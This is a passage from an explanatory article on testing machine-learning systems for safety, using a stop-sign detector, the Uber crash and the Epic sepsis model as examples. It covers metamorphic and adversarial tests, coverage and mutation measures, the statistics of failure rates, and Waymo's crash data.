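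Uber's software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour. The software switched several times between labels, first calling her a vehicle, then an unknown object, and later a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it repeatedly treated her as standing still or moving along the next lane. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held off braking for one second, and the car hit her at 39 miles per hour. Uber had built in the delay to avoid reacting to false alarms.

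Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company limited them to certain roads, speeds and weather, but those limits did not cover what people might do there. Uber knew that people crossed between junctions, because it trained its human operators to expect it. It could have required the software to predict, within a set time, the path of anyone entering the road at any point, including at night and with a bicycle. Measuring average accuracy in classifying pedestrians would not have tested whether the software met that requirement.

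The crash had other causes besides the missing requirement. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was that the operator was looking at her phone instead of the road, and it listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking. After the crash, Uber changed the software to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere and to keep an object's history when its label changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

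### A label in dispute: the Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model in 2018 that warns hospitals when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

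Researchers usually score such models by the probability that they rank a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three independent studies of 922,754 patients and found a score of 0.65, with results for individual hospitals from 0.54 to 0.72. In one of the studies, at the University of Michigan, the model's alerts identified only 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

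Epic and the researchers who evaluated its sepsis prediction tool had tested it against different labels. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. Testers can't use a requirement to "predict sepsis" to settle such a dispute unless it also defines when sepsis begins.

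The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by repeating the doctor's judgment. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that the use of antibiotics as an input, the choice of labels and differences between hospitals may all have contributed to the gap.

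Epic addressed some of these problems in a second version, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, and it scored between 0.82 and 0.92, close to or above Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But when they set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, at most 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The alert threshold needed for this ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected.

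The test also left out some of the most urgent cases. The researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving, before blood count results were available. They did this on Epic's advice, because the model's early scores were unstable. These patients made up 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site. A hospital that wants warnings about these patients needs a separate requirement and some other way to meet it.

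## Testing behaviour and measuring how thorough the tests are

Labelling takes so much staff time that most of a carmaker's frames will never have labels. Testers can still use unlabelled frames to find a detector's mistakes, for example when it changes its answer although the road sign has not changed, or when two programs disagree about the same frame. A team with thousands of such tests also needs to know whether they would catch a faulty detector, because the tests may all check much the same thing.

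### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation is the rule behind a metamorphic test, a method that Cannavale and colleagues rarely found in open-source projects. It specifies how a known change to the input should affect the output. Let T be a change to a picture and R a relation between two outputs. The rule is valid for a set of pictures D if

R(f*(x), f*(T(x))) is true for every picture x in D,

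where f* is a detector that never makes a mistake. No such detector exists, so engineers have to justify the rule by reasoning about road signs. Testers then run the real detector f on x and on T(x), check whether R holds, and report the share of pictures for which it doesn't.

In a simple relation based on brightness, T multiplies every pixel value by 1.2, and R requires the detector to report the same signs, in boxes that overlap by at least 90%. D must exclude frames already so bright that the change would wash out the sign's face.

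To test a small shift, the tester crops two pictures from one large frame, taking the second from ten pixels further left so that everything in it appears ten pixels further right. The detector should report the same signs in both, with every box moved ten pixels to the right in the second. D excludes signs that the edge of either picture cuts off.

A third relation, based on mirroring the scene, would work for pictures of cats but is wrong for road signs. T flips the picture from left to right, and R requires the same signs with their boxes in the mirrored positions. Flipping an arrow that means "turn left" produces one that means "turn right", so a perfect detector would change its answer and fail the test. The flip also reverses the word on a stop sign, and nobody has specified what a detector should do with a sign that does not exist on any road. In Britain, it also moves most signs to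 the right-hand side, where they may apply to other traffic.

The mistake is easy to miss if developers have also added flipped pictures to the training data without changing the labels. The detector may then have learned to ignore the direction of arrows, in which case it will pass the test. Engineers could make the relation valid by limiting D to symmetrical signs such as "no entry", and by using it only to check what a sign is, not whether the car must obey it.

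When a detector violates a valid relation, at least one of its two answers is wrong, though someone has to look at the pictures to find out which. A pass is much weaker evidence, because a detector that never reported a sign would satisfy the brightness and shift relations on every frame. Metamorphic tests can therefore only supplement tests on labelled images.

### Perturbation and adversarial tests

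In a perturbation test, testers degrade labelled pictures in steps, for example with five strengths of blur or camera noise, and score the detector at each step. Some loss of accuracy is acceptable, and the test measures how quickly accuracy falls. If the detector fails, engineers can use the strength at which it stopped meeting its requirement to set the limits of the operational design domain. A pass applies only to the disturbances tested, so a detector that copes with blur and low light separately may still fail on a sign that is both blurred and dark.

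Adversarial tests look for the worst small change instead of a typical one. A common method, projected gradient descent, searches for the change δ that makes the model's error as large as possible:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with no pixel changed by more than ε.

Here y is the correct label and L measures how wrong the output is. The program calculates how each pixel affects the error, nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the error, cuts back any change larger than ε, and repeats. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.03, no pixel changes by more than about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital picture. Most people would not notice a change that small.

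If an adversarial search succeeds, it has found a picture almost identical to a real one that the detector gets wrong. That picture may never occur on the road by chance, so the result gives little evidence of how often the car will miss a sign. It matters more if an attacker can control the detector's input. A sticker on a sign needs a different test because it changes a few pixels a lot. If the search fails, a better search might still succeed. Adversarial tests are not enough on their own, since the detector also has to handle pictures that nobody has tampered with.

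### Fuzzing

Fuzzing comes from ordinary software testing, where one program feeds another huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether it crashes. To test a detector, the fuzzer randomly alters real frames, for example by rotating them or changing the contrast. It runs the detector on each new frame and checks for a crash, an impossible output such as a box with negative width, or a violated metamorphic relation. A coverage-guided fuzzer also keeps any frame that produces a new pattern of activity inside the network and makes further changes to it. *TensorFuzz* (2018) introduced coverage-guided fuzzing for neural networks.

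Early papers often judged fuzzers by how much new activity they produced in a network's neurons, the simple units that each calculate a number from the outputs of others. *DeepHunter* (2018) reports that its fuzzer raised one measure, which counts neurons pushed outside their normal range, from 0.7% to 10.3% on a small image network. The fuzzer did reach unusual states, but those states may be unrelated to mistakes on the road.

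A crash is a fault whatever the picture shows, but a changed answer may not be, because after enough random changes the picture may no longer show a recognisable sign. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a comparison of several generators in which the changed pictures often no longer matched their original labels. Another study it covers found that generators tend to produce many versions of the same mistake, using only a few kinds of change. Someone therefore has to inspect the failures and group them before counting them. If the fuzzer finds no failures, the model may still have faults that a longer run would find.

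### Comparison with a reference

Testers can also run a second program on the same frames and look at where the two disagree. *DeepXplore* (2017) did this with several networks trained for the same task. It altered pictures until at least one network gave a different answer from the rest, so it needed no new labels. A carmaker could likewise compare a new sign detector with last year's and have a person check only the frames on which they disagree.

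When the programs disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement is reassuring only if the programs are unlikely to share mistakes, and two networks trained on the same pictures may both miss faded signs. A surveyor's list of every sign on the test route would be a more independent reference. It would reveal signs that both networks missed, but it would have to be up to date, and it would not show in which frames a lorry hid a sign.

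### What formal verification can prove

Testing a few thousand altered pictures does not show how the model handles the rest. Formal verification uses mathematics to check whether a property holds for every picture in a defined set. For a sign classifier, the property might be that it outputs "stop" for every picture in which no pixel differs from a given photograph by more than ε.

One way to prove this is to run the network on ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a neuron calculates 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier repeats this for each layer. If the lowest possible score for "stop" is still above the highest possible score for any other sign, the verifier has proved the property. The ranges usually become too wide with each layer, because the calculation does not account for the same pixels affecting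 many neurons. When the result is inconclusive, the verifier divides the problem into smaller cases and tries again, but there can be so many cases that it runs out of time.

Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and nothing if it ran out of time, but lost 150 points for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN, which combines ranges with division into cases, won in 2026. Researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

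The networks in the competition ranged from about 100 learned numbers to 138 million, but a network could be included without any tool proving anything about it. One set of problems used three traffic-sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.7 million learned numbers. They took colour pictures of between about 30 by 30 and 64 by 64 pixels, which is roughly the size of a cropped sign and far smaller than a frame from a car's camera. The tools had six hours for 45 of these problems, an average of eight minutes per problem.

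Both the size of the network and the number of inputs that can vary matter. One set included image generators with up to 68 million learned numbers, but only five inputs could vary. The largest network, an image classifier, had about 150,000 inputs that could vary.

A proof of this kind covers only one photograph and small changes to it, and engineers cannot easily describe a wet, half-hidden sign as a limit on each pixel. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs with rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results very close to a limit can change with the software that runs the network. A proof can still be valuable for a small network with few inputs, such as one that advises a pilot based on five measurements. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that formal methods are among the techniques under study in Europe to satisfy the aviation regulator.

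### Code coverage, and why it fails for networks

For ordinary code, engineers judge a set of tests partly by how much of the program the tests run. Suppose a program contains the instruction "if the sign is less than 40 metres away, brake", followed by "record the distance". A single test with a sign at 30 metres runs every statement, so statement coverage is 100%. But the test doesn't check that the car keeps going when the sign is 50 metres away. Decision coverage requires a test for each outcome of the condition, so it would reveal the missing test.

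These measures are useful because tests cannot reveal a fault in code they never run. But a network contains few or no such decisions. It multiplies and adds its learned numbers in the same order whatever the picture shows, so a single test can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out.

### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* proposed counting neurons instead. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates:

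NC(S, t) = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for at least one x in S) / (number of neurons in the network).

S is the set of tests, and out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x, scaled between 0 and 1 within its layer. The tester chooses the threshold t. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons. Four have outputs above 0, so coverage is 67% with a threshold of 0. Only one has an output above 0.75, so the same test has 17% coverage with that threshold.

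Published figures for neuron coverage vary widely. In *DeepXplore*, 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all neurons. Differences in the networks and thresholds could explain this, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without knowing both. Later measures divide each neuron's output range into sections, or count outputs beyond the range seen in training, which makes full coverage harder to reach.

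The more important question is whether tests with higher coverage find more faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test sets, with more than 200,000 pictures in total, for eight networks that recognised digits or objects or steered a car. They used two adversarial methods and added a term to each that rewarded activity in more neurons. Coverage had a strong positive relation to the success of the attacks in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative relation in 33. Raising coverage also tended to make the pictures less natural, as it did in 44 of 64 results.

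The experiment is good evidence against using neuron coverage as a target for generating tests. It is weaker evidence about using coverage to measure existing tests, because an attack designed both to fool the network and to activate more neurons may be worse at fooling it than one designed only to fool it. The researchers also counted only successful attacks as defects. They do not call neuron coverage useless, and they compare their result with earlier doubts about whether code coverage predicts how well tests find faults in ordinary software.

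*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the faults credited to high coverage probably came from the adversarial search that produced the tests. Other studies used ordinary pictures. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* summarises 19 empirical studies up to May 2025, including one that found no significant relation between neuron coverage and errors on natural pictures. Surprise coverage did better in some of the 19 studies. It measures how widely the tests range from familiar to unfamiliar, by comparing the network's internal activity with its activity on the training data. A 2025 study compared coverage with the rate at which models violated metamorphic relations. Some coverage measures were linked to that rate, but the link did not hold when the researchers changed the dataset, the metamorphic relation or the number of tests.

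### The defenders' reply

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) accept that measures based on single neurons reveal little about the quality of tests. They attribute this to measuring neurons individually when neurons in a layer work together. They propose a measure that adds up how much the outputs in each layer vary, separately and in combination. In their experiments, this measure distinguished good test sets from poor ones better than the older measures did.

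Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that this is not a coverage measure, because adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the set still includes the first two tests. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring tests that don't raise the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same pictures 20 times, the lowest value was up to 10.4% below the highest. The measure also has no maximum, so a team cannot tell when it has tested enough.

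Kim and colleagues partly defend coverage, arguing that a good measure of breadth need not rise with every fault found, because a test set made up only of strange pictures might expose many faults while leaving most normal situations untested. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) makes the more modest claim that several coverage measures together can help developers understand and debug a network. Both points are reasonable, but neither would justify accepting a sign detector just because its tests had reached 90% neuron coverage. That percentage doesn't distinguish between an inactive neuron that detects snow and one that does nothing useful.

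### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures more directly how well tests find faults. Engineers create faulty versions of the model, called mutants, and run the tests on them. A mutant is "killed" if the tests distinguish it from the original, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed. A surviving mutant may mean that a test is missing, although some changes are harmless.

Engineers can plant the fault before or after training. Before training, they might mislabel some of the pictures, remove part of the data or set the learning rate badly. After training, they can add noise to the learned numbers or switch off some neurons, which takes far less time because they don't have to retrain the model.

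Training involves chance, so a single comparison can mislead. Researchers train the original and the mutant several times and calculate how often each test input reveals the difference:

KP(x) = (number of pairs in which the original is right about x and the mutant is wrong) / (number of pairs).

If a picture of a faded stop sign reveals the fault in three of five pairs, its killing probability is 0.6.

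The score is useful only if mutants resemble the mistakes people make. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, checked this against 86 real faults from public collections. They estimated the probability that an input which reveals a mutant also reveals the real fault. The typical value was above 0.5 for most kinds of change made before training, and about 0.6 for the best kind. The best kind of change made after training reached about 0.5. Mutants made before training came closest to the real fault in 56 of the 86 cases, though the researchers counted ties in favour of these mutants.

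Killing a mutant is therefore fair evidence, but far from a guarantee, that a test would catch a real fault. The match was poorer for the 19 faults in training data than for the 67 in programs. This is a drawback for a sign detector, because wrong labels and missing weather conditions are among its most likely faults.

The other drawback is the time required. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (Ahmed and Makedonski, 2026) cites a case in which creating and analysing mutants of a small handwritten-digit network took more than 123 hours. Ahmed and Makedonski cut the number of mutants by up to 55.6% by choosing kinds of change that produced realistic, hard-to-kill mutants. If the time fell in proportion, the digit network would still take about 55 hours. A team with a large detector could keep the more time-consuming mutants for major releases and use changes made after training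 for routine checks.

Even a large standard test set can do badly by this measure. Kim and colleagues made 101 mutants of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. CIFAR-10's own test set killed only 44. A set of slightly altered pictures killed 46, although none of the alterations changed the original network's answer. The difference is small, and some of the surviving mutants may have been harmless. But the result suggests that pictures close to the point where a network's answer changes are worth including even if the network classifies them correctly, because a later version may not.

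### Mutants, operating conditions and real faults

Coverage of operating conditions measures how well the tests cover the conditions found on the road, rather than how much of the network they exercise. One example is the number of different signs photographed in heavy rain at night. Assessors can easily understand this measure, and the team can use gaps in coverage to decide what to film next. However, counting pictures does not show whether a bad detector would fail the tests.

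Suppose 200 of 10,000 test frames show signs on rainy nights. The original detector finds 9,700 signs, including 190 of those 200. Engineers then train a mutant without any rainy-night images. It finds only 110 of the 200 but does as well as the original on the rest, so the overall score falls only from 97% to 96.2%. If the only requirement is 95% overall, the mutant passes. The test set includes rainy nights, but engineers would need a separate pass mark for them to catch the fault.

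A test set can also kill every mutant and still omit fog, if nobody made a mutant that fails in fog. The two measures work best together. A team can use its list of operating conditions to choose which training pictures to remove, then check that each resulting mutant fails its pass marks. Both measures still depend on someone having thought of the condition.

Researchers cannot yet rank all these methods by the real faults they find. Kim and colleagues write that a comprehensive benchmark of real faults in neural networks is still missing, and that studies of coverage have mostly used adversarial examples instead. Real faults are hard to collect. Ahmed and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which researchers could reproduce only about 3% of the deep-learning faults developers reported on two popular websites.

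A company can build a small benchmark by keeping every faulty version of its detector and recording how each fault was found. Whenever it changes its tests, it can run them on these versions and count how many they reject. The count will be biased towards the kinds of fault the company already knows how to find, so faults that drivers or accident investigators discovered deserve particular attention.

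## How many tests it takes to support a failure rate

A sign detector that has passed every test may still miss the next sign. The more tests it passes, the lower the failure rate a company can claim for it, provided that the tests resemble real driving and their results are independent. A company can run enough tests to show that its detector misses fewer than one sign in a thousand, but not enough to show the lower failure rates that aviation requires.

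### When every test passes

Suppose a detector misses a share p of stop signs, and each test uses a different sign, chosen at random from those the car will meet. The chance that the detector finds all n signs is (1 − p)^n. The tester makes n large enough that a detector with a miss rate of p or worse would pass at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For small values of p, the required number of tests without a failure is about 3/p, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Showing that a detector misses fewer than 5% of signs takes 59 signs without a miss, and showing that it misses fewer than 0.1% takes 2,995. If the 0.1% limit applies separately to rainy nights, the team needs 2,995 signs photographed on rainy nights. A failure rate of one in a billion per hour requires about 3 billion hours of testing, or 342,000 years on one computer.

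This test has 95% confidence, but that does not mean a detector that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the limit. If a company tests ten detectors with failure rates just above the limit, using new signs each time, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. At 99% confidence, the required number of tests rises to about 4.6/p.

### When some tests fail

A test that allows no misses needs the fewest signs, but it rejects many good detectors. A detector that misses 1% of signs is well within a 5% limit, yet it has only a 55% chance of finding all 59 signs in the test. The company can allow a few misses if it tests more signs.

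| Failures allowed | Tests for a 5% limit | Tests for a 0.1% limit | Hours for a limit of one in a billion per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 2,995 | 3.0 billion |
| 1 | 93 | about 4,740 | 4.7 billion |
| 2 | 124 | about 6,290 | 6.3 billion |
| 5 | 208 | about 10,510 | 10.5 billion |

With 208 signs and five misses allowed, the same detector passes about 98% of the time.

The team must choose a row before it starts. If its practice is to test 59 signs and, after a single miss, add 34 more to try to pass on the next row, a detector that misses 5% of signs will pass about 7.5% of the time. If engineers retrain the detector after a miss, the count starts again because the earlier passes belong to a different model. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make a similar point about ordinary software. A repair can introduce a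 new fault, and they see no way to rule this out except to run the repaired program for a long time.

### Why frames are not independent tests

Hawkins's first requirement lets the detector miss a stop sign in 5% of frames. Suppose the camera takes ten frames of each sign. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing a sign in all ten is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. If the detector gives the same answer for every frame of a sign, the chance is 5%.

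Real detectors fall in between. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation r, which is 0 if the results for different frames are independent and 1 if all frames of a sign give the same result. In the beta-binomial, a common model of partly shared errors, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the chance of missing all ten frames to about three in a million, and a correlation of 0.8 raises it to about 2.7%.

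Correlation also reduces what a test set is worth. For n frames with m frames of each sign, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

For 10,000 frames of 500 signs, m is 20. If r is 0.8, the frames are worth about 617 independent tests. Taking 100 frames of each sign would increase the total to 50,000 frames, but they would be worth only about 623 independent tests. Taking ten frames of each of 1,000 signs would keep the total at 10,000 frames, and they would be worth about 1,220 independent tests.

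If the detector finds the sign in all 10,000 frames, a team that treats the frames as independent will claim a miss rate below 0.03%. With 617 effective tests, the limit is about 0.5%. This is still a rough guide, because the formula is meant for the precision of an average, and a team cannot estimate r from results that contain no misses. Counting the 500 signs instead of the frames is safer and gives a limit of 0.6%.

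Errors on different signs can also share a cause, such as a lens that stays dirty for a whole drive. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, note that a sudden change in driving conditions can make a vehicle fail several times in a row, and that one failure can corrupt a program's internal state and cause more failures. They calculated how much confidence an assessor can justify when failures may cluster. In some cases a perfect record justified less confidence than one with a few failures. A plausible reason is that isolated failures are evidence against clustering, while a perfect record may mean only that the car has not yet entered the conditions in which it fails repeatedly.

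### Failure rates too low to test

In aviation, a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is not too strict. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this limit would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system for a similar rate, a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. If engineers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

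Testing faster than real time helps only if the system acts rarely. If a safety system had to respond once a day, and testers could simulate each response in a tenth of a second, the expected time to test one copy would fall from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. Flight controls and sign detectors process ten or more inputs a second, so simulating them at that speed saves no time.

Engineers could instead try to predict the failure rate from the progress of debugging. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to below 0.1% as programmers removed the first few bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

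Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by estimating how likely a program is to keep running after a period without failure. If an assessor has no other evidence, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000, and only a 9% chance of running for another 10,000. Both papers are about ordinary software, but the calculations do not depend on how the program was written, so they also apply to learned models.

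### RAND's calculation for driverless cars

Deaths in car crashes are more common than catastrophic failures of aircraft systems, but still too rare for a short test to establish their rate. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

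| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without an event to show a rate no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row gives the mileage at which a fleet that really is 20% safer than human drivers has an 80% chance of being shown to be safer. A fleet with one-fifth of the human death rate would need fewer miles. It would have an 87% chance of passing a test of about 580 million miles that allows up to two deaths.

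Kalra and Paddock conclude that companies cannot use test driving alone to show before release that their cars are safe enough. Companies can add evidence from earlier work, use redundant parts, simulate rare dangers or count less serious events that happen more often.

### Evidence from before the test

An assessor who already has good reason to trust a detector needs fewer tests. Salako and Zhao describe a cautious method for calculating how many, called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the detector misses no more than one sign in 10,000. The method then uses the least favourable assumptions consistent with that belief. In this example, those assumptions are a 90% chance that the miss rate is exactly one in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is just over one in 1,000.

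If the detector then finds 830 signs without a miss, far fewer than 2,995, the assessor can be 95% confident that it misses no more than one in 1,000. An assessor who started with 50% confidence would need about 3,270 signs. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the same calculation still requires 830 million hours, even when the assessor starts with 90% confidence in a rate ten times lower.

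The 90% also needs evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a company that has used the same development method on n earlier products, all of which met their targets. With no other information, the chance that the next product will meet its target is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the company would need eight successes to justify 90%. The earlier products must also have been similar to the new one, and there is no accepted way to measure that similarity. Salako and Zhao add that if failures may be correlated and the assessor starts with too little confidence, even good test results will eventually reduce that confidence.

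Records of earlier driving can also help support a failure rate, but they need enough detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a runtime monitor that either lets the car carry on or intervenes. In their example, the monitor makes two needless interventions and fails to intervene twice in 50,000 decisions. If the log records only that four errors occurred, an assessor cannot tell how many were dangerous. Salako and Muhammad found that attempts to use such data cautiously could still lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

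### Redundant parts

Engineers can also combine parts whose individual failure rates take fewer tests to support. In the earlier example, a map and a detector with miss rates of one in 500 and one in 1,000 together miss one sign in 500,000, if their errors are independent. The team could test the map on about 1,500 signs and the detector on about 3,000, instead of testing the pair on 1.5 million.

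The errors may not be independent, though. A temporary stop sign at roadworks is likely to be missing from the map, and it may also be dirty, badly placed or half hidden by a lorry. If the detector misses one in ten of the signs that the map lacks, the car will miss one sign in 5,000, which is 100 times the rate the team calculated. To rule this out, the team has to test the detector on about 3,000 signs that are missing from the map. In normal driving a car would pass 1.5 million signs before it met that many, so testing the map and detector separately has not reduced the driving needed. The team could go looking for roadworks, but it would have to show that the signs there are typical of those the map lacks.

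Butler and Finelli make the same objection to running several versions of a program and taking a majority vote. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, so even versions written with no contact between the programmers tend to fail together. In the experiments they cite, this redundancy improved reliability, but by much less than calculations that assume independence would suggest.

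### Simulation of rare dangers

A simulator can present a dangerous situation far more often than it occurs on the road. Testers correct for this by giving each failure less weight, a method called importance sampling. If a situation arises once in a million miles of real driving but once in 100 simulated miles, each failure in it counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. Simulation can therefore greatly reduce the number of test miles needed, if the simulator is realistic and the testers know how common each situation is on the road.

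Rejecting a poor system takes much less evidence than accepting a good one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. A few days of driving would be enough to detect a crash rate that high, but confirming a rate close to the human one would take millions of miles, even for ordinary crashes.

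### Commoner events and the driverless record

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths in RAND's figures, so a company can measure them much sooner. The largest set of published results comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities. Waymo's *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. Waymo compares its crashes with the number expected from human drivers in the same areas, and its published differences and percentages imply these counts:

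| Outcome of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |

Such large differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The last row has only three crashes, but if the human figure is accurate and the crashes are independent, the true reduction is at least 87% at 95% confidence. Insurance claims, which do not depend on police reports, also show large reductions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

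The record for deaths is less conclusive. Waymo's mileage is close to RAND's 275 million, but that figure applies only if nobody dies in those miles. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Instead, it offers a simulation in which its software avoided every reconstructed fatal crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. But reconstructions of human crashes cannot include crashes that only a driverless car would cause.

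For the same reason, fewer injuries do not guarantee fewer deaths. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg had a fault that might have caused few minor crashes beforehand. Waymo's improvement also varies by type of crash, with 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A false stop-sign detection could cause a rear-end crash, but Waymo's totals do not show how many followed an unnecessary stop.

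The comparison has other limits. It leaves out freeways, the five areas get little snow, and Waymo adjusts the human figures for location but not for time of day. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. In July 2026, Waymo was preparing to operate without drivers in Denver, where it snows regularly, and had begun testing its software in a new model of car. The existing record is weaker evidence of safety in Denver or in the new car.

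Waymo also combines the results of many software versions. It drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so a version that the whole fleet used for one month would cover about 17 million. If nobody died, by the zero-failure rule we could conclude only that the version's death rate was below 18 per 100 million miles, a limit 16 times the human rate in RAND's calculation. One month would be enough to check injury crashes, since human drivers would have had more than 60 over that distance.

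All this evidence comes from cars already carrying passengers, and it does not give the miss rate of any one component. A car that misses a stop sign usually crosses the junction unharmed because nothing is coming, so the maker of a sign detector has to count missed signs directly. It can collect 3,000 different signs for this without putting a driverless car on the road.

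## Testing the pipeline, the whole system and each new version

A miss rate measured on 3,000 stop signs applies to one trained detector running on the testers' computer and software. In the car, other programs resize each frame before it reaches the detector, the detector runs on a smaller processor, and the decision software acts on its output. A fault in any of these can make the car miss signs that the detector found in the test. Roads also change after release, and each round of retraining produces a different detector.

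### Data checks and tests of the training code

In *The ML Test Score* (2017), Google engineers Breck, Cai and colleagues present a checklist of 28 tests. They compare training to compiling, the step in which a computer turns a programmer's code into a finished program. A model comes from data as well as code, so the data need tests too.

One test compares the data with a schema, a written list of what the data should look like. For the sign detector, the schema might require every frame to have the same size, every labelled box to lie inside its frame, and at least 20% of frames to show night scenes. A program can check each new batch of training data against the schema, and live frames against the requirements that still apply. Breck and colleagues suggest writing down some expectations before looking at the data. A team that based its schema only on its existing pictures might accept a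 collection with no night scenes as normal.

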